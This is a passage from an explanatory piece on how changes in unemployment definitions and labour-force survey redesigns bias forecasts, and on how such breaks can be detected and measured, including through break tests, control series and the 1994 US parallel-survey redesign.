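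These were shifts in the economy, not in how it was measured. For GDP, the researchers used a single edition of the data because changes in methods and classifications between editions would have created apparent breaks. Still, a random walk should do at least as well after a definition change, since the whole shift happens in the first month.

### What happens when the forecaster refits the model

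Re-estimating the model on all the data, from before and after the change, reduces the bias but distorts the estimate of persistence.

An autoregression with one fixed average has only one way to account for a rate that stays below that average for years: very high persistence. Suppose a share p of the sample comes from after the break. In a long sample, the estimated persistence is approximately

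(ρV + p(1 − p)δ²) / (V + p(1 − p)δ²)

With ρ = 0.9, V = 1, δ = −2 and half the data on each side of the break, the estimate of ρ is 0.95. If the standard deviation of the series is half a point instead, the estimate is 0.98. The half-life of an ordinary shock appears to rise from under seven months to more than thirteen in the first case, and to almost three years in the second, although the economy adjusts as fast as before.

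The refitted average is about 7%, halfway between the old and new ones. With persistence of 0.95, the model now forecasts 6.46% for a year ahead when the economy is at its new average of 6%. That is an overestimate of 0.46 points, down from 1.44. If a bad winter then raises the rate to 7%, it will on average fall back to 6.28% within a year, but the refitted model predicts 7% because that is its estimated average. Refitting therefore reduces the constant bias but makes the model underestimate how quickly the rate recovers.

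An unmodelled level shift can also mislead tests for a unit root. A series has a unit root when ρ = 1, which means that shocks never fade and there is no average to return to. The tests check whether ρ could plausibly be 1, so if the shift has pushed the estimate up to 0.98, they may well suggest a unit root that isn't there. Hendry and Neale demonstrated this in 1991, as Castle and colleagues (2024) note. They add that the distortion can help forecasts. As the estimate approaches 1, the model becomes close to a random walk, and an error in the average matters less and less.

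Their model of British unemployment from 1862 to 2009 gives an idea of the size of the effect. It relates unemployment to its values in the two previous years and to a measure of how profitable it is to hire. The coefficients on the two past values add up to 0.87, but the sum drops to 0.72 when the researchers add step indicators for shifts around 1920–1922, 1929–1930, 1938 and 1974. Much of the apparent persistence therefore came from unmodelled shifts.

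High persistence is sometimes real, however. When the model's dynamics can also change after 1974, the sum is 0.66 for the earlier period and 0.89 for the later one, and the typical out-of-sample forecast error falls from 0.65 points to 0.40. Something other than the level of unemployment seems to have changed in the 1970s, and a step indicator alone could not capture it.

### When unemployment is the predictor

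A new definition of unemployment also affects forecasts of variables such as wages or output, whose definitions haven't changed. If an equation multiplies the unemployment rate by a coefficient β, a redefinition that changes the measured rate by δ moves the forecast by βδ.

The equation for British wage growth in Castle and colleagues (2024) makes a good example. It is a version of the Phillips curve, the idea that wages and prices rise faster when unemployment is low. The version without step indicators, estimated on 1862–2009, is

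wage growth = 2.7 + 0.833 × last year's inflation − 1.182 × change in unemployment − 0.160 × last year's unemployment

with everything in percentage points. Suppose a new definition lowers the unemployment rate by 2 points. In the first year, the change in unemployment contains a false fall of 2 points, which raises the forecast of wage growth by 2.4 points. From the second year on, the change is correct again but last year's unemployment is 2 points lower than it would have been, which adds 0.3 points every year. This is the same jump followed by a small constant, now in a forecast of wages. The equation fails several statistical checks, so nobody should rely on the exact numbers, but any equation of this form would behave in the same way.

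Equations that link output and unemployment often use only changes. The best known, Okun's law, relates economic growth to the change in the unemployment rate. A level shift distorts forecasts from such an equation only once. If each one-point fall in unemployment normally goes with two points of extra growth, a two-point fall caused only by the new definition adds four points of growth to the forecast that will not happen. An equation that uses the level of unemployment, or its gap from an assumed normal rate, would be wrong every time until somebody re-estimates the normal rate.

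Such equations also break down for economic reasons, which makes it harder to attribute their errors to a changed definition. Castle and colleagues (2016) report that in Britain a 2% fall in GDP in 1991–1992 raised unemployment from 7% to 10%, while a 6% fall in 2008–2009 raised it from 5.5% to only 8%. A model that predicted unemployment from output growth, estimated on data from 1990–2008, forecast a far larger rise than occurred. A forecaster who saw only these errors might have suspected a change in the survey.

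Shifts in two predictors sometimes cancel. Clements and Hendry study a model estimated on fully revised data and then applied to first estimates that are systematically too high or too low. These errors affect the forecasts in the same way as a shift in the average, unless they offset each other in the combination of variables that the model uses. Likewise, a model that uses the gap between youth and adult unemployment rates would be unaffected by a new definition that lowered both rates by the same amount. But Nigeria's one-hour rule widens the gap between the youngest and oldest groups by 5.8 points in the data for the end of 2020.

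### Forecasts built on flows into and out of unemployment

Some of the most accurate short-term forecasts of US unemployment don't start from the unemployment rate alone. Barnichon and Nekarda (2012), in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, compare unemployment to the water in a bathtub, whose level depends on how fast water runs in and out. They use an inflow rate s, at which workers lose or leave their jobs, and an outflow rate f, at which unemployed people find one. If both stayed constant, the unemployment rate would settle at

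u* = s / (s + f)

The forecast for next month is a weighted average of u* and the current rate, with a weight of 1 − e^(−(s + f)) on u*. For longer horizons, a vector autoregression forecasts s and f, and the calculation is repeated month by month. For 1976–2006, the model's typical error for the current quarter was 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, though the staff forecasts were more accurate a year ahead. Meyer and Tasci (2015), in *Lessons for Forecasting Unemployment in the United States*, also found that forecasts based on flow rates do well in the near term.

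The weak point is the data on how long people have been unemployed. Barnichon and Nekarda calculate the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment within a month as

F = 1 − (Uₜ₊₁ − Uˢₜ₊₁) / Uₜ

where Uˢ is the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks. Anyone unemployed for longer than that next month must already be unemployed now, so everybody else in Uₜ has left. The outflow rate f is −ln(1 − F), and the inflow rate is whatever value of s then reproduces next month's unemployment.

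In January 1994 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics changed how its household survey records how long people have been unemployed. Interviewers used to ask unemployed people every month how long they had been looking for work. Now, if someone was also unemployed in the previous month's interview, the survey adds the weeks since that interview to the duration already on file. The change reduced the number of people recorded as short-term unemployed, leaving a clear break in that series, although estimates from a parallel run showed no significant effect on the overall unemployment rate.

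Suppose unemployment is steady at 6% and 40% of the unemployed are short-term, so F is 40%. If the new questionnaire lowers the short-term count by a tenth, F falls to 36%, and both f and s fall by about 13%. Because they fall in proportion, u* is still 6%, and a forecaster who holds both rates constant makes no error.

The error arises when a forecaster predicts the inflow and outflow rates with a model fitted to the old data. Both rates now look unusually low, so the model predicts that they will rise back to their old averages, the inflow rate faster than the outflow rate. Barnichon and Nekarda cite a quarterly persistence of 0.73 for the inflow rate and 0.91 for the outflow rate. With these values, separate autoregressions predict that the inflow rate will recover about 72% of its drop within a year and the outflow rate only 31%. This raises the predicted u* to 6.3%, and the unemployment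 forecast rises with it. The overestimate comes entirely from the changed question about duration, and the unemployment rate itself has no break.

Barnichon and Nekarda's actual model forecasts the two rates jointly and includes job vacancies and benefit claims, so the size of the error could be quite different. They estimate it on the latest 15 years of data, so a break in January 1994 stays in the sample until the start of 2009. Their good average results include those years but don't show how accurate the forecasts were just after the redesign. They warn about a related problem in the 2008–2009 recession, when an unusually large share of people who had just lost their jobs reported having been unemployed for more than five weeks. This made the measured outflow rate too low, and they expected this could worsen the forecasts.

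How soon such an error affects the forecast depends on the country. *Forecasting unemployment across countries* (Barnichon and Garda, 2016) reports that unemployment closes 90% of its gap from u* in about four months in the United States but takes almost three years in Germany. A mistaken u* would therefore distort a US forecast within a few months, whereas in Germany most of the error would appear at horizons of a year or more, where flow data are most useful to European forecasters.

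Portugal had an even larger break in its flows. In early 2011 its statistical office tightened the criteria for each status and moved most interviews to the telephone. Neves (2014), in *Labor Market Flows after the redesign of the Portuguese Labor Force Survey*, follows the same people from one quarter to the next. Before the redesign, 1.2% of the labour force moved from employment to outside the labour force in an average quarter, and 1.2% moved the other way. Afterwards the figures were 4.1% and 3.8%. Moves from unemployment into work rose from 1.1% to 2.5%. The unemployment rate was rising steeply at the time but did not jump comparably, because the extra moves in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

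A deep recession began at almost the same time, so the redesign may not be the only cause of the jump in flows. Neves controls for the business cycle and still finds a significant jump in all six flows between the three states. He also points out that the flow from employment to unemployment was 1.8% of the labour force in early 2009 and 3.4% at the end of 2012, even though GDP was falling slightly faster in early 2009. Social security records, which the new survey did not affect, show no break in the number of people leaving jobs. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that the redesign caused most of the jump. A forecaster using these flows would have faced a large break that someone using only the unemployment rate would not have noticed.

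### When more than the level changes

The formulas so far assume that δ is the same every month. This is true only if the people whose status changes make up the same share of the population in every season and throughout the business cycle.

Suppose instead that the new unemployment rate is always three-quarters of the old one. When the old rate is 8%, the new one is 6% and δ is −2. In a recession that would have raised the old rate to 12%, the new rate is 9% and δ is −3. A forecaster who had learned to subtract 2 points would predict 10%, which is a point too high. In a boom with an old rate of 4%, the same correction gives 2%, a point below the new rate of 3%. The new series has cyclical and seasonal swings a quarter smaller than the old one's. Taking logarithms removes the problem in this special case, because the log of the new rate differs from the log of the old one by a constant.

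The shift δ often varies over time. The cyclical response changes when the reclassified group grows or shrinks with the economy, as it did in Italy during the pandemic. The seasonal pattern changes when the group's size varies over the year, as the measured number of own-use farmers does. If δ is −3 in winter and −1 in summer, subtracting 2 all year gives forecasts that are a point too high every winter and a point too low every summer. These errors cancel out over the year, so a check of the average error would miss the problem.

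Persistence can change too. If a new rule no longer counts people who tend to stay unemployed for years, those still counted move in and out of unemployment faster, and the new series probably has a lower ρ than the old one. A model corrected only for the level would then still predict recoveries that are too slow.

Neves finds that the redesign changed the level of the Portuguese flows, but finds no sign that it changed their seasonal pattern or their response to recessions. But his data end in 2012 and include only eight quarters of the new survey. They cover each season twice and include no boom to compare with the recession, so he could easily have missed a moderate change in either pattern.

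## Finding and dating a break in the data

Statistical offices document most measurement changes, and reading the documentation is quicker and more reliable than testing the data. They announce redesigns in advance, describe them in release notes and mark the first affected period in their tables, often with the letter b for "break". Tests are mainly useful for finding undocumented changes and for checking whether a documented change affected the data.

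### Release notes and break flags

A forecaster needs to know which series the change affects, which month is the first to use the new definition, whether the statistical office switched the whole sample at once, and whether it revised earlier figures. The break is dated by the month the data describe, which can be well before the month of publication.

US labour-force data have a documented break in January 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made its annual update to the population estimates behind its survey weights. According to BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*, the update lowered the estimated number of employed people by 1.4 million, the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points and the employment rate by 0.5 points. The unemployment rate did not change, so a forecaster who watched only that rate would have missed the break.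 BLS did not revise the official figures for earlier months, even though the update corrects for population changes that had built up since 2020.

A government shutdown delayed the update by a month, so BLS introduced it in March with the February figures and revised January at the same time. A forecaster who saved the first January figure and never replaced it would date the break to February instead of January.

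Some changes have no single date. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) explains that households in Australia's labour force survey give eight monthly interviews, and that a new design takes eight months to reach all eight groups. If the new design lowers the measured unemployment rate by 2 points and every group has equal weight, the published rate falls by a quarter of a point a month for eight months. That looks much more like a gradual improvement in the economy than a change of measure. The Australian office's estimation method also draws on past months, which smooths the break further. Separate figures for each group would show the jump clearly, because each group switches in a single month.

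Documents can also omit a change in how people understand a question. In 2026, while modernising its survey, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) found that young people might be interpreting a question about attending education differently. *Update on the Labour Force Modernisation and future release plans* reports that the ABS paused the affected tables while it investigated.

### British and American redesigns in late 2026

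Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has been running the new, online-first Transformed Labour Force Survey alongside its old Labour Force Survey since February 2022. The planned date for switching the headline figures to the new survey has moved several times. In November 2023 ONS was aiming for March 2024, and it later aimed for November 2026, with a possible delay into 2027. In July 2026 it assessed the new survey with its main users and concluded that it was not ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) now schedules a progress check in January 2027, a second full assessment in July 2027 and, if the evidence supports it, the switch in November 2027.

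Given this history, a forecaster should treat the November 2027 date as provisional. The likely size of the break is also uncertain. In April 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) still listed an analysis of the discontinuities between the two surveys as something ONS should publish.

Meanwhile, ONS has been rebuilding the old survey's sample since late 2023, which can move the figures without any formal switch. ONS also ran short of telephone interviewers for a time in 2026. McKeown and Lambert report that the shortage had a minimal effect on the headline estimates but a small, noticeable effect on average and total hours worked. Forecasters of hours should therefore mark those months.

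In the United States, BLS and the Census Bureau want to let households answer the Current Population Survey online. The share of households that respond has dropped from just over 90% to under 70% in 15 years, and interviewers' visits are expensive. Under an early plan, the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2023 Modernization Efforts*, households would be able to answer online by 2027. A notice reproduced in The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) sets a goal of phasing in changes from 2027 through 2028.

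That looks optimistic next to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). In April the agencies had not yet run a field test large enough to measure how online answers differ from those given to an interviewer. They proposed a parallel run of about 18 months with 45,000 households a month. It is part of a plan that would cost about $60 million a year and include online answers in the official figures only in the third year. Even if the parallel run began in January 2027, it would last until mid-2028. The agencies scheduled public presentations for late October and November 2026, including a Census Bureau (2026) webinar, which forecasters can check for a firmer date.

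### Testing a known date

When the first month of the new measure is known, the usual choice is the Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960. It checks whether the coefficients of a regression differ before and after a given date. The inputs are the series, the regression and the date. For a first-order autoregression with step indicator Sₜ, the forecaster fits

yₜ = a + b yₜ₋₁ + c Sₜ + d Sₜyₜ₋₁ + error

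and tests whether c and d are both zero. Let R₀ be the sum of squared errors when they are set to zero, R₁ the sum when they are free, q the number of coefficients under test (here 2), n the number of observations and k the number of coefficients in the larger regression (here 4). The statistic is

F = [(R₀ − R₁) / q] / [R₁ / (n − k)]

A large F means that allowing for a break improves the fit by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. If a recession begins in the same month as the new questionnaire, F will be large whether or not the questionnaire changed the figures. The test also needs several observations after the break, and its critical values are valid only if the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the data. A forecaster who spots a dip on a chart and then tests that month will find "significant" breaks far too often.

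The step also has the wrong shape for a definition change. As the error formulas for an autoregression showed, the change enters the equation as δ in the first month and (1 − ρ)δ in every later month, whereas a plain step has the same value in all these months. Suppose ρ is 0.9, the monthly shocks have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 points and the rate shifts by 0.3 points. With 37 months of new data and the other parameters known, a plain step gives an average t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.1, while a term with the correct shape, Sₜ − ρSₜ₋₁, gives 1.7. Adding a separate indicator for the first month also avoids the problem but requires estimating one more coefficient.

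### Searching for unknown dates

If the break date is unknown, the forecaster can run the Chow test at every plausible date and take the largest F-statistic. This is the Quandt likelihood ratio test. The inputs are the series, the regression and a range of dates to search, often the central 70% of the sample. The largest of many F-statistics is high even without a break, so the test uses stricter critical values than a single Chow test.

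*Nonstationarity II*, a section of an online econometrics textbook, applies the test to a model that predicts US GDP growth from past growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. In data for 1962–2012, the largest F is 6.65, for a break at the end of 1980, which exceeds the 1% critical value of 6.02. For an ordinary F-test of three coefficients at a date fixed in advance, the 1% critical value is only about 3.8.

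The estimated date is approximate, and the test also rejects stability when the coefficients drift slowly and there is no single break to date. For forecasters, the worst limitation is that the search leaves out both ends of the sample. With ten years of monthly data, a search of the central 70% skips the last 18 months, so it cannot find a break caused by last year's redesign.

Series with several breaks need a different procedure. Nigeria, for example, changed its hours threshold twice in little more than a decade, and the pandemic added an economic shift. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method in 1998. The forecaster supplies the series, the regression, a maximum number of breaks and a minimum length for each segment between them. For each number of breaks, an algorithm finds the dates that minimize the total sum of squared errors. The forecaster then chooses the number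 of breaks by testing one against none, two against one, and so on. Each test uses the largest F statistic obtained by splitting one of the existing segments, and the forecaster stops when that statistic is no longer significant.

The search can stop too early if breaks offset each other. If a new definition lowers the unemployment rate by 2 points and a recession raises it by 2 points three years later, splitting the sample at any single date may not improve the fit much, and the search then finds no breaks even though a model with two would fit well. Bai and Perron therefore also offer a test of no breaks against any number up to the maximum. The search can also miss breaks that are closer together than the minimum segment length. If that minimum is 15% of a ten-year sample, the search cannot find two breaks less than 18 months apart, so a case like Portugal's in 2011, where a redesign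 and a deep recession nearly coincided, would probably appear as one break.

Forecasters who publish every month can also monitor their errors as they arrive. The inputs are the one-month forecast errors e and their normal standard deviation σ, estimated before monitoring begins. The statistic is the running total

Cₖ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / σ

Without a break, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, and their total, Cₖ, has a standard deviation of √k. A break makes the total drift in one direction, and the month the drift began is a rough estimate of the break's date.

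A total outside ±2√k would be unusual in a single check. But a forecaster who checks every month for three years will see the total cross that limit at least once in roughly a quarter of cases even when nothing has changed, so continuous monitoring needs wider limits. Falling response rates also cause false alarms, because the errors get larger and a σ estimated ten years ago is too small.

Monitoring works very well for large breaks but can take years to detect small ones. If σ is 0.2, a shift of −2 points produces a first error ten times the normal size. A shift of −0.3 points adds an average of −1.5 to the total in the first month and, with ρ at 0.9, only −0.15 in each later month. On average, the total would take about 13 years to cross even the narrow limit.

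### A candidate step at every date

Step-indicator saturation doesn't need a break date, a maximum number of breaks or a minimum length between them. Castle and colleagues use it to look for shifts anywhere in a sample, including the last few months. With 120 months of data and a first-order autoregression, a simple version works like this:

1. Start with the model without breaks, which contains a constant and last month's rate.
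2. Create a step indicator for every month from the third onwards, 118 in total.
3. Split the candidates into blocks, because a regression can't estimate 118 steps and two other coefficients from so few observations. Add the first 59 to the model, note which are significant at a strict level such as 0.1%, and remove them all. Do the same with the other 59.
4. Put the steps that passed into one regression and drop those that are no longer significant.
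5. Read off the dates and sizes of the steps that remain.

Castle and colleagues use Autometrics, software that repeats the search with blocks of different sizes until it finds no more significant steps. The strict significance level of 0.1% keeps false discoveries rare. Of 118 irrelevant steps, an expected 0.12 would pass by chance, compared with about six at the 5% level.

A definition change should produce a recognisable pair of steps in an autoregression. The term δ(Sₜ − ρSₜ₋₁) equals a step of δ in the first month under the new definition plus a step of −ρδ one month later. If δ = −2, ρ = 0.9 and the definition changes in April, the search should find a step of −2.0 in April and one of +1.8 in May. A reform that gradually lowers unemployment by the same amount would produce a single step of −0.2. Finding the pair therefore suggests a measurement change but does not prove it.

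A step in the final month of the series could still be an error in that month's figure. Castle and colleagues have also extended the method to breaks that change a series' persistence.

### Why small breaks escape detection

Even a forecaster who knows the date, the old average and the persistence can miss a moderate break. Suppose monthly shocks have standard deviation σ and m observations have arrived since the first new one. After subtracting the old model's forecasts, the forecaster has one error that averages δ and m errors that average (1 − ρ)δ. Regressing these errors on 1 for the first month and 1 − ρ for the others gives an estimate of δ with standard error

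σ / √(1 + m(1 − ρ)²)

The first month contributes 1 to the sum under the root. With ρ = 0.9, each later month contributes only 0.01, so it takes a hundred of them to add as much information as the first. A persistent series wanders from its average for years at a time even without a break, so a low rate three years after the change is weak evidence of what happened on the day of the change.

For σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the table shows how large an estimated shift must be to count as significant.

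| Months after the first new one | Standard error of δ (points) | Significant at 5% if above | Significant at 0.1% if above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 120 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

After three years, an estimated shift of 0.3 points is still not significant at the 5% level. Because estimates vary around the true value, a true shift of 0.3 would be detected about 40% of the time at that level, but only about 6% of the time at the 0.1% level used in step-indicator saturation. Detecting it 80% of the time at the 5% level would take more than twenty years of new data. These figures are too favourable, because in practice the forecaster also has to estimate the average, the persistence and often the date of the break.

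Lower persistence makes the standard error much smaller. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.06 after 36 months, so a shift of 0.3 is easy to see.

A non-significant test is therefore weak evidence that a redesign had no effect. A shift of 0.3 points in a labour force of 30 million is 90,000 people and would bias every long-range forecast. Survey noise makes such a shift harder to detect. BLS reports that fewer than 50 changed responses can now move the US unemployment rate by 0.1 points. It expects its proposed parallel run to detect a difference of 0.25 points with two months of data. On the assumptions in the table, an estimate of that size from the published series alone would take about twelve years to become significant.

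### Comparing the survey with a control series

A control series is a related series that the measurement change does not affect, such as the number of people claiming benefits. If the survey figure jumps while the control follows its usual path, the jump probably comes from a change in the survey. If the two series move together as they normally do, the cause is probably a change in the economy.

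| Survey series | Control series | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Follows its usual path | Measurement change in the survey |
| Jumps | Jumps by the usual proportion | Change in the economy |
| Follows its usual path | Jumps | Change in the control's own rules |

In the example with five months of invented data, the published unemployment rate fell by 2.2 percentage points in April. Suppose a 1% fall in benefit claims normally goes with a fall of 0.08 points in the unemployment rate, and claims fell by 2.5% that month. The economy then accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in the rate, and the new measure accounts for the other 2.0.

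A control series also makes smaller breaks easier to detect. If it explains half the variance of the monthly shocks, σ falls from 0.2 to 0.14, and the average t-statistic for a 0.3-point shift after 36 months rises from 1.7 to 2.5. A full time-series model can estimate the shift and the link to the control together. Using a control depends on the relationship between the two series staying the same. The relationship between British output and unemployment, for instance, was quite different in 2008–2009 from what it had been in the early 1990s.

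The United States has many candidate series. *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, combines new benefit claims, job postings, internet searches, hiring and layoff rates, and several other series to predict the unemployment rate shortly before its release. From January 2018 to April 2025, the predictions had an average absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a forecast of no change.

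However, the combined prediction is an imperfect control because a survey redesign can affect it too. One input is the consensus forecast of the unemployment rate, which would change if economists had read about the redesign and allowed for it. The weights on the inputs are also chosen to match flow rates calculated from the household survey, so re-estimating them on new data would carry the survey's break into the prediction. Claims or job postings on their own are safer controls.

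Benefit series have breaks too. If a forecaster had used Germany's register of jobseekers as the control in January 2005, when the benefit reform took effect, the survey would have seemed to miss a rise in unemployment. The Chicago model divides new claims by the number of workers covered by unemployment insurance to allow for changes in eligibility. Forecasters can make that kind of adjustment only when they know about the rule change.

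A control series can be useful when a break has no clear date. In Britain in October 2026, the Labour Force Survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll tax records showed 92,000 fewer. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the ONS thought improvements to the survey had probably raised the growth figure.

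*Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes research that links survey responses to individual payroll records and reweights the survey to match them. Reweighting lowers the employment rate at the peak of the pandemic, raises it by 0.8 points at the beginning of 2024, when the survey's sample had just begun to recover from its low point, and makes little difference in 2025. A test for a single lasting step would fit this pattern poorly, because the error changed sign and then faded.

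Linking individual records also lets the researchers allow for differences in whom each source counts as an employee. Their estimate of the bias is smaller than some earlier ones, which suggests that part of the gap between survey and payroll totals reflects these differences rather than error. The work is still a proof of concept. If ONS adopted payroll weights for its official figures, payroll data would no longer be an independent check on the survey.

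Payroll records are much less helpful for unemployment, which changes far less than employment when researchers reweight the survey. Curtis (2026) points out in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* that the published unemployment rate fell to 4.6% in November 2026, even though the number of benefit claimants rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000 over the same three months. He takes this as a sign that the official figures are unreliable. They may well be, but unemployment could really have fallen despite the fall in payrolls and the rise in claimants, because people who leave payroll jobs can become self-employed or leave the labour force, and some claimants have jobs.

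## Measuring the break by running old and new surveys side by side

In a published series, the old and new measures never cover the same month, so a forecaster has to estimate what one of them would have shown. In a parallel run, the statistical office conducts both surveys at the same time and compares their results. Both surveys measure the same economy, so the gap between their results is an estimate of the level shift δ. But the gap also includes the effects of any other differences between the surveys. In 1994 this led American statisticians to expect a jump in the unemployment rate several times larger than the one that probably occurred.

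### Allocating households and interviewers

The safest design is to draw one sample and assign each household at random to the old or the new survey. The two groups then differ only by chance. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) point out in *Quality procedures for survey transitions* that offices can make the comparison more precise by randomising within small regions, which also saves interviewers long journeys.

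Interviewers are harder to allocate. If each interviewer conducts both surveys, differences between interviewers cancel out, but they may confuse the two questionnaires. If each conducts only one, the office has to allocate them at random as well, or one survey may get most of the experienced staff. Either way, interviewers need training, and the office may have to discard the first months of data while they get used to the new method.

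Australia's statistics office randomised its interviewers when it introduced computer-assisted interviewing. According to van den Brakel and colleagues (2017), 10% of them began using the new method in October 2003. The office raised the share to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August, which gave it time to react if something went wrong. In *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, Smith (2024) recommends a similar sequence that ends with a small part of the sample still on the old method.

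Comparing one old survey with one new survey measures only the total effect of everything that changed, which is usually all forecasters need. To separate the effects of a new questionnaire, interview method and sampling method, a statistical office would need eight groups, one for each combination of old and new, and each group would be small.

### Sample size and duration

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. At the 5% significance level and with 80% power, the smallest difference that a parallel run can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. With n₁ people in the old survey, n₂ in the new one and a standard deviation of σ between individuals, that standard error is

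σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose the unemployment rate is about 7%, which makes σ 25.5 percentage points, and the old survey covers 60,000 people in the labour force.

| Difference to detect (points) | People needed in the new survey |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 31,000 |
| 0.4 | 68,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,060,000 |

Enlarging the new survey's sample is not enough to detect a break smaller than 0.29 points, because the old survey's sampling error remains. The office would have to enlarge the old survey too, or run both for longer.

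These numbers apply to simple random samples. Real surveys include neighbours and members of the same household, whose answers resemble each other. In the US Current Population Survey for April 1996, the standard error of the unemployment rate was 0.075 percentage points by the formula for simple random samples and 0.107 after allowing for the sample design (Polivka and Miller 1998, *The CPS after the Redesign*). The variance was about twice as large, so detecting a given difference would take about twice as many people.

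A longer run helps most when the households surveyed are new each month. For the Dutch redesign of 2021, *Transition plan for the redesign of the Dutch Labour Force Survey* (van den Brakel and Das, 2020) puts the standard error of the break in the number of unemployed people at 24,000 for a run of three months, 17,000 for six and 12,000 for twelve. The US survey gains less from extra months because three-quarters of its households return the next month. A full year also shows whether the break varies with the seasons.

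The ideal sample is often too expensive. For a 2007 test of census methods in England and Wales, planners wanted to detect a 2% difference in response within each of five types of area. That would have taken 600,000 households, but they could afford only 100,000.

### The US redesign of 1994

The Current Population Survey used almost the same questionnaire from 1967 to 1993. Interviewers first asked what a person had been doing for most of last week, choosing the wording by the person's appearance, as instructed. Someone who looked like a homemaker might hear "keeping house or something else?", with no mention of work. From January 1994, interviewers used laptops instead of paper forms and asked everybody whether they had done any work for pay. They also gave the exact dates of the reference week, asked about family businesses, and checked whether people on layoff expected their employer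 to recall them.

The definition of unemployment hardly changed. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb explain in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* that people waiting to start a new job now had to have looked for work in the past four weeks to count as unemployed, but this group was very small. The biggest change in definition concerned discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking and are outside the labour force under both the old and new rules. The redesign therefore mostly changed the questions and collection methods.

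From July 1992 to December 1993, the Census Bureau tested the new method on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month, a fifth the size of the main survey. In 1993 the unemployment rate averaged 7.3% in the parallel survey and 6.8% in the main one. The 0.5-point gap had a 90% margin of error of 0.2 points, although it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points in individual months. Given that margin, a year of parallel data was enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.35 points or more, so the gap was too large to dismiss as noise. For teenagers, the smallest detectable difference was more than 2 points.

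The result was also plausible. Cohany and her co-authors suggested that the new questions made it clearer that the survey covered casual work and casual job search. This was consistent with the larger gap for women, whose unemployment rate was 7.1% in the parallel survey and 6.5% in the main one.

BLS published several versions of the expected increase, which are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | Increase in the unemployment rate (points) |
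|---|---|
| Parallel survey minus main survey, 1993 average | 0.45 |
| Expected in January 1994 | 0.48 |
| Expected from June 1994 | 0.56 |

The raw gap of 0.45 points, which BLS rounded to 0.5, doesn't account for some of the differences between the parallel survey of 1993 and the main survey of 1994. The main survey was about to adopt population weights based on the 1990 census, which alone raised the rate by about 0.10 points. Telephone centres would conduct only 12.5% of its interviews in January, compared with 18% in the parallel survey, which lowered the expected rate by 0.08 points. Adjusting for these differences, and for a small one in how the two surveys calculated their weights, brought the gap to 0.48 points. BLS expected the share of telephone-centre interviews to catch up by June, which would remove the 0.08-point reduction and bring the gap to 0.56 points.

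Because monthly results from the small sample were noisy, BLS also modelled what the redesigned survey would have shown in each month from September 1992. Miller reports in *What Would the Unemployment Rate Have Been* that this roughly halved the sampling variability. But the model used only data from the two surveys, so it could not remove an error that affected the parallel survey in every month.

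### The two samples swap methods

In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method, and the parallel sample switched to the old one until May to show what the unemployment rate would have been without the redesign. If the new method raised the rate by half a point, the parallel survey should have shown a rate about half a point below the main survey's. Instead, its rate remained higher. Something about the parallel survey other than the questionnaire seemed to be raising its rate.

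To separate the two effects, Polivka and Miller assume that each published rate is the sum of a true monthly value, an effect of the survey (main or parallel), an effect of the method (old or new) and a sampling error. They measure everything relative to the main survey before 1994. Write P for the parallel-survey effect, N₁ for the effect of the new method before January 1994 and N₂ for its effect afterwards. The old method may also have worked differently after January, for instance because different people applied it, so let O be that change. The average gaps between the parallel and main surveys are then

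before January 1994: P + N₁

from January 1994: P + O − N₂

There are four unknowns but only two average gaps to estimate them from. Infinitely many combinations fit, and the model is therefore "not identified" without further assumptions. Polivka and Miller list three reasonable sets of assumptions and choose the one in which both methods work the same way before and after January. Then N₁ = N₂ = N and O = 0, which gives

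P = (gap before + gap after) / 2

N = (gap before − gap after) / 2

They estimate that N, the new-method effect, is 0.079 points, with a standard error of 0.076, and that the parallel-survey effect is 0.41 points. These estimates imply average gaps of 0.49 points before the swap and 0.33 points after it. The results under the other two sets of assumptions follow from these gaps.

| Assumptions | New method before 1994 | New method from 1994 | Change in old method from 1994 | Parallel-survey effect |
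|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods work as before | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.41 |
| No parallel-survey effect; new method works as before | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.82 | 0 |
| No parallel-survey effect; old method works as before | +0.49 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. One reason to prefer the first is that the other two are hard to believe. Without a parallel-survey effect, either the old questionnaire suddenly produced unemployment rates 0.8 points higher than before, or the new one raised the rate in 1993 and lowered it in 1994.

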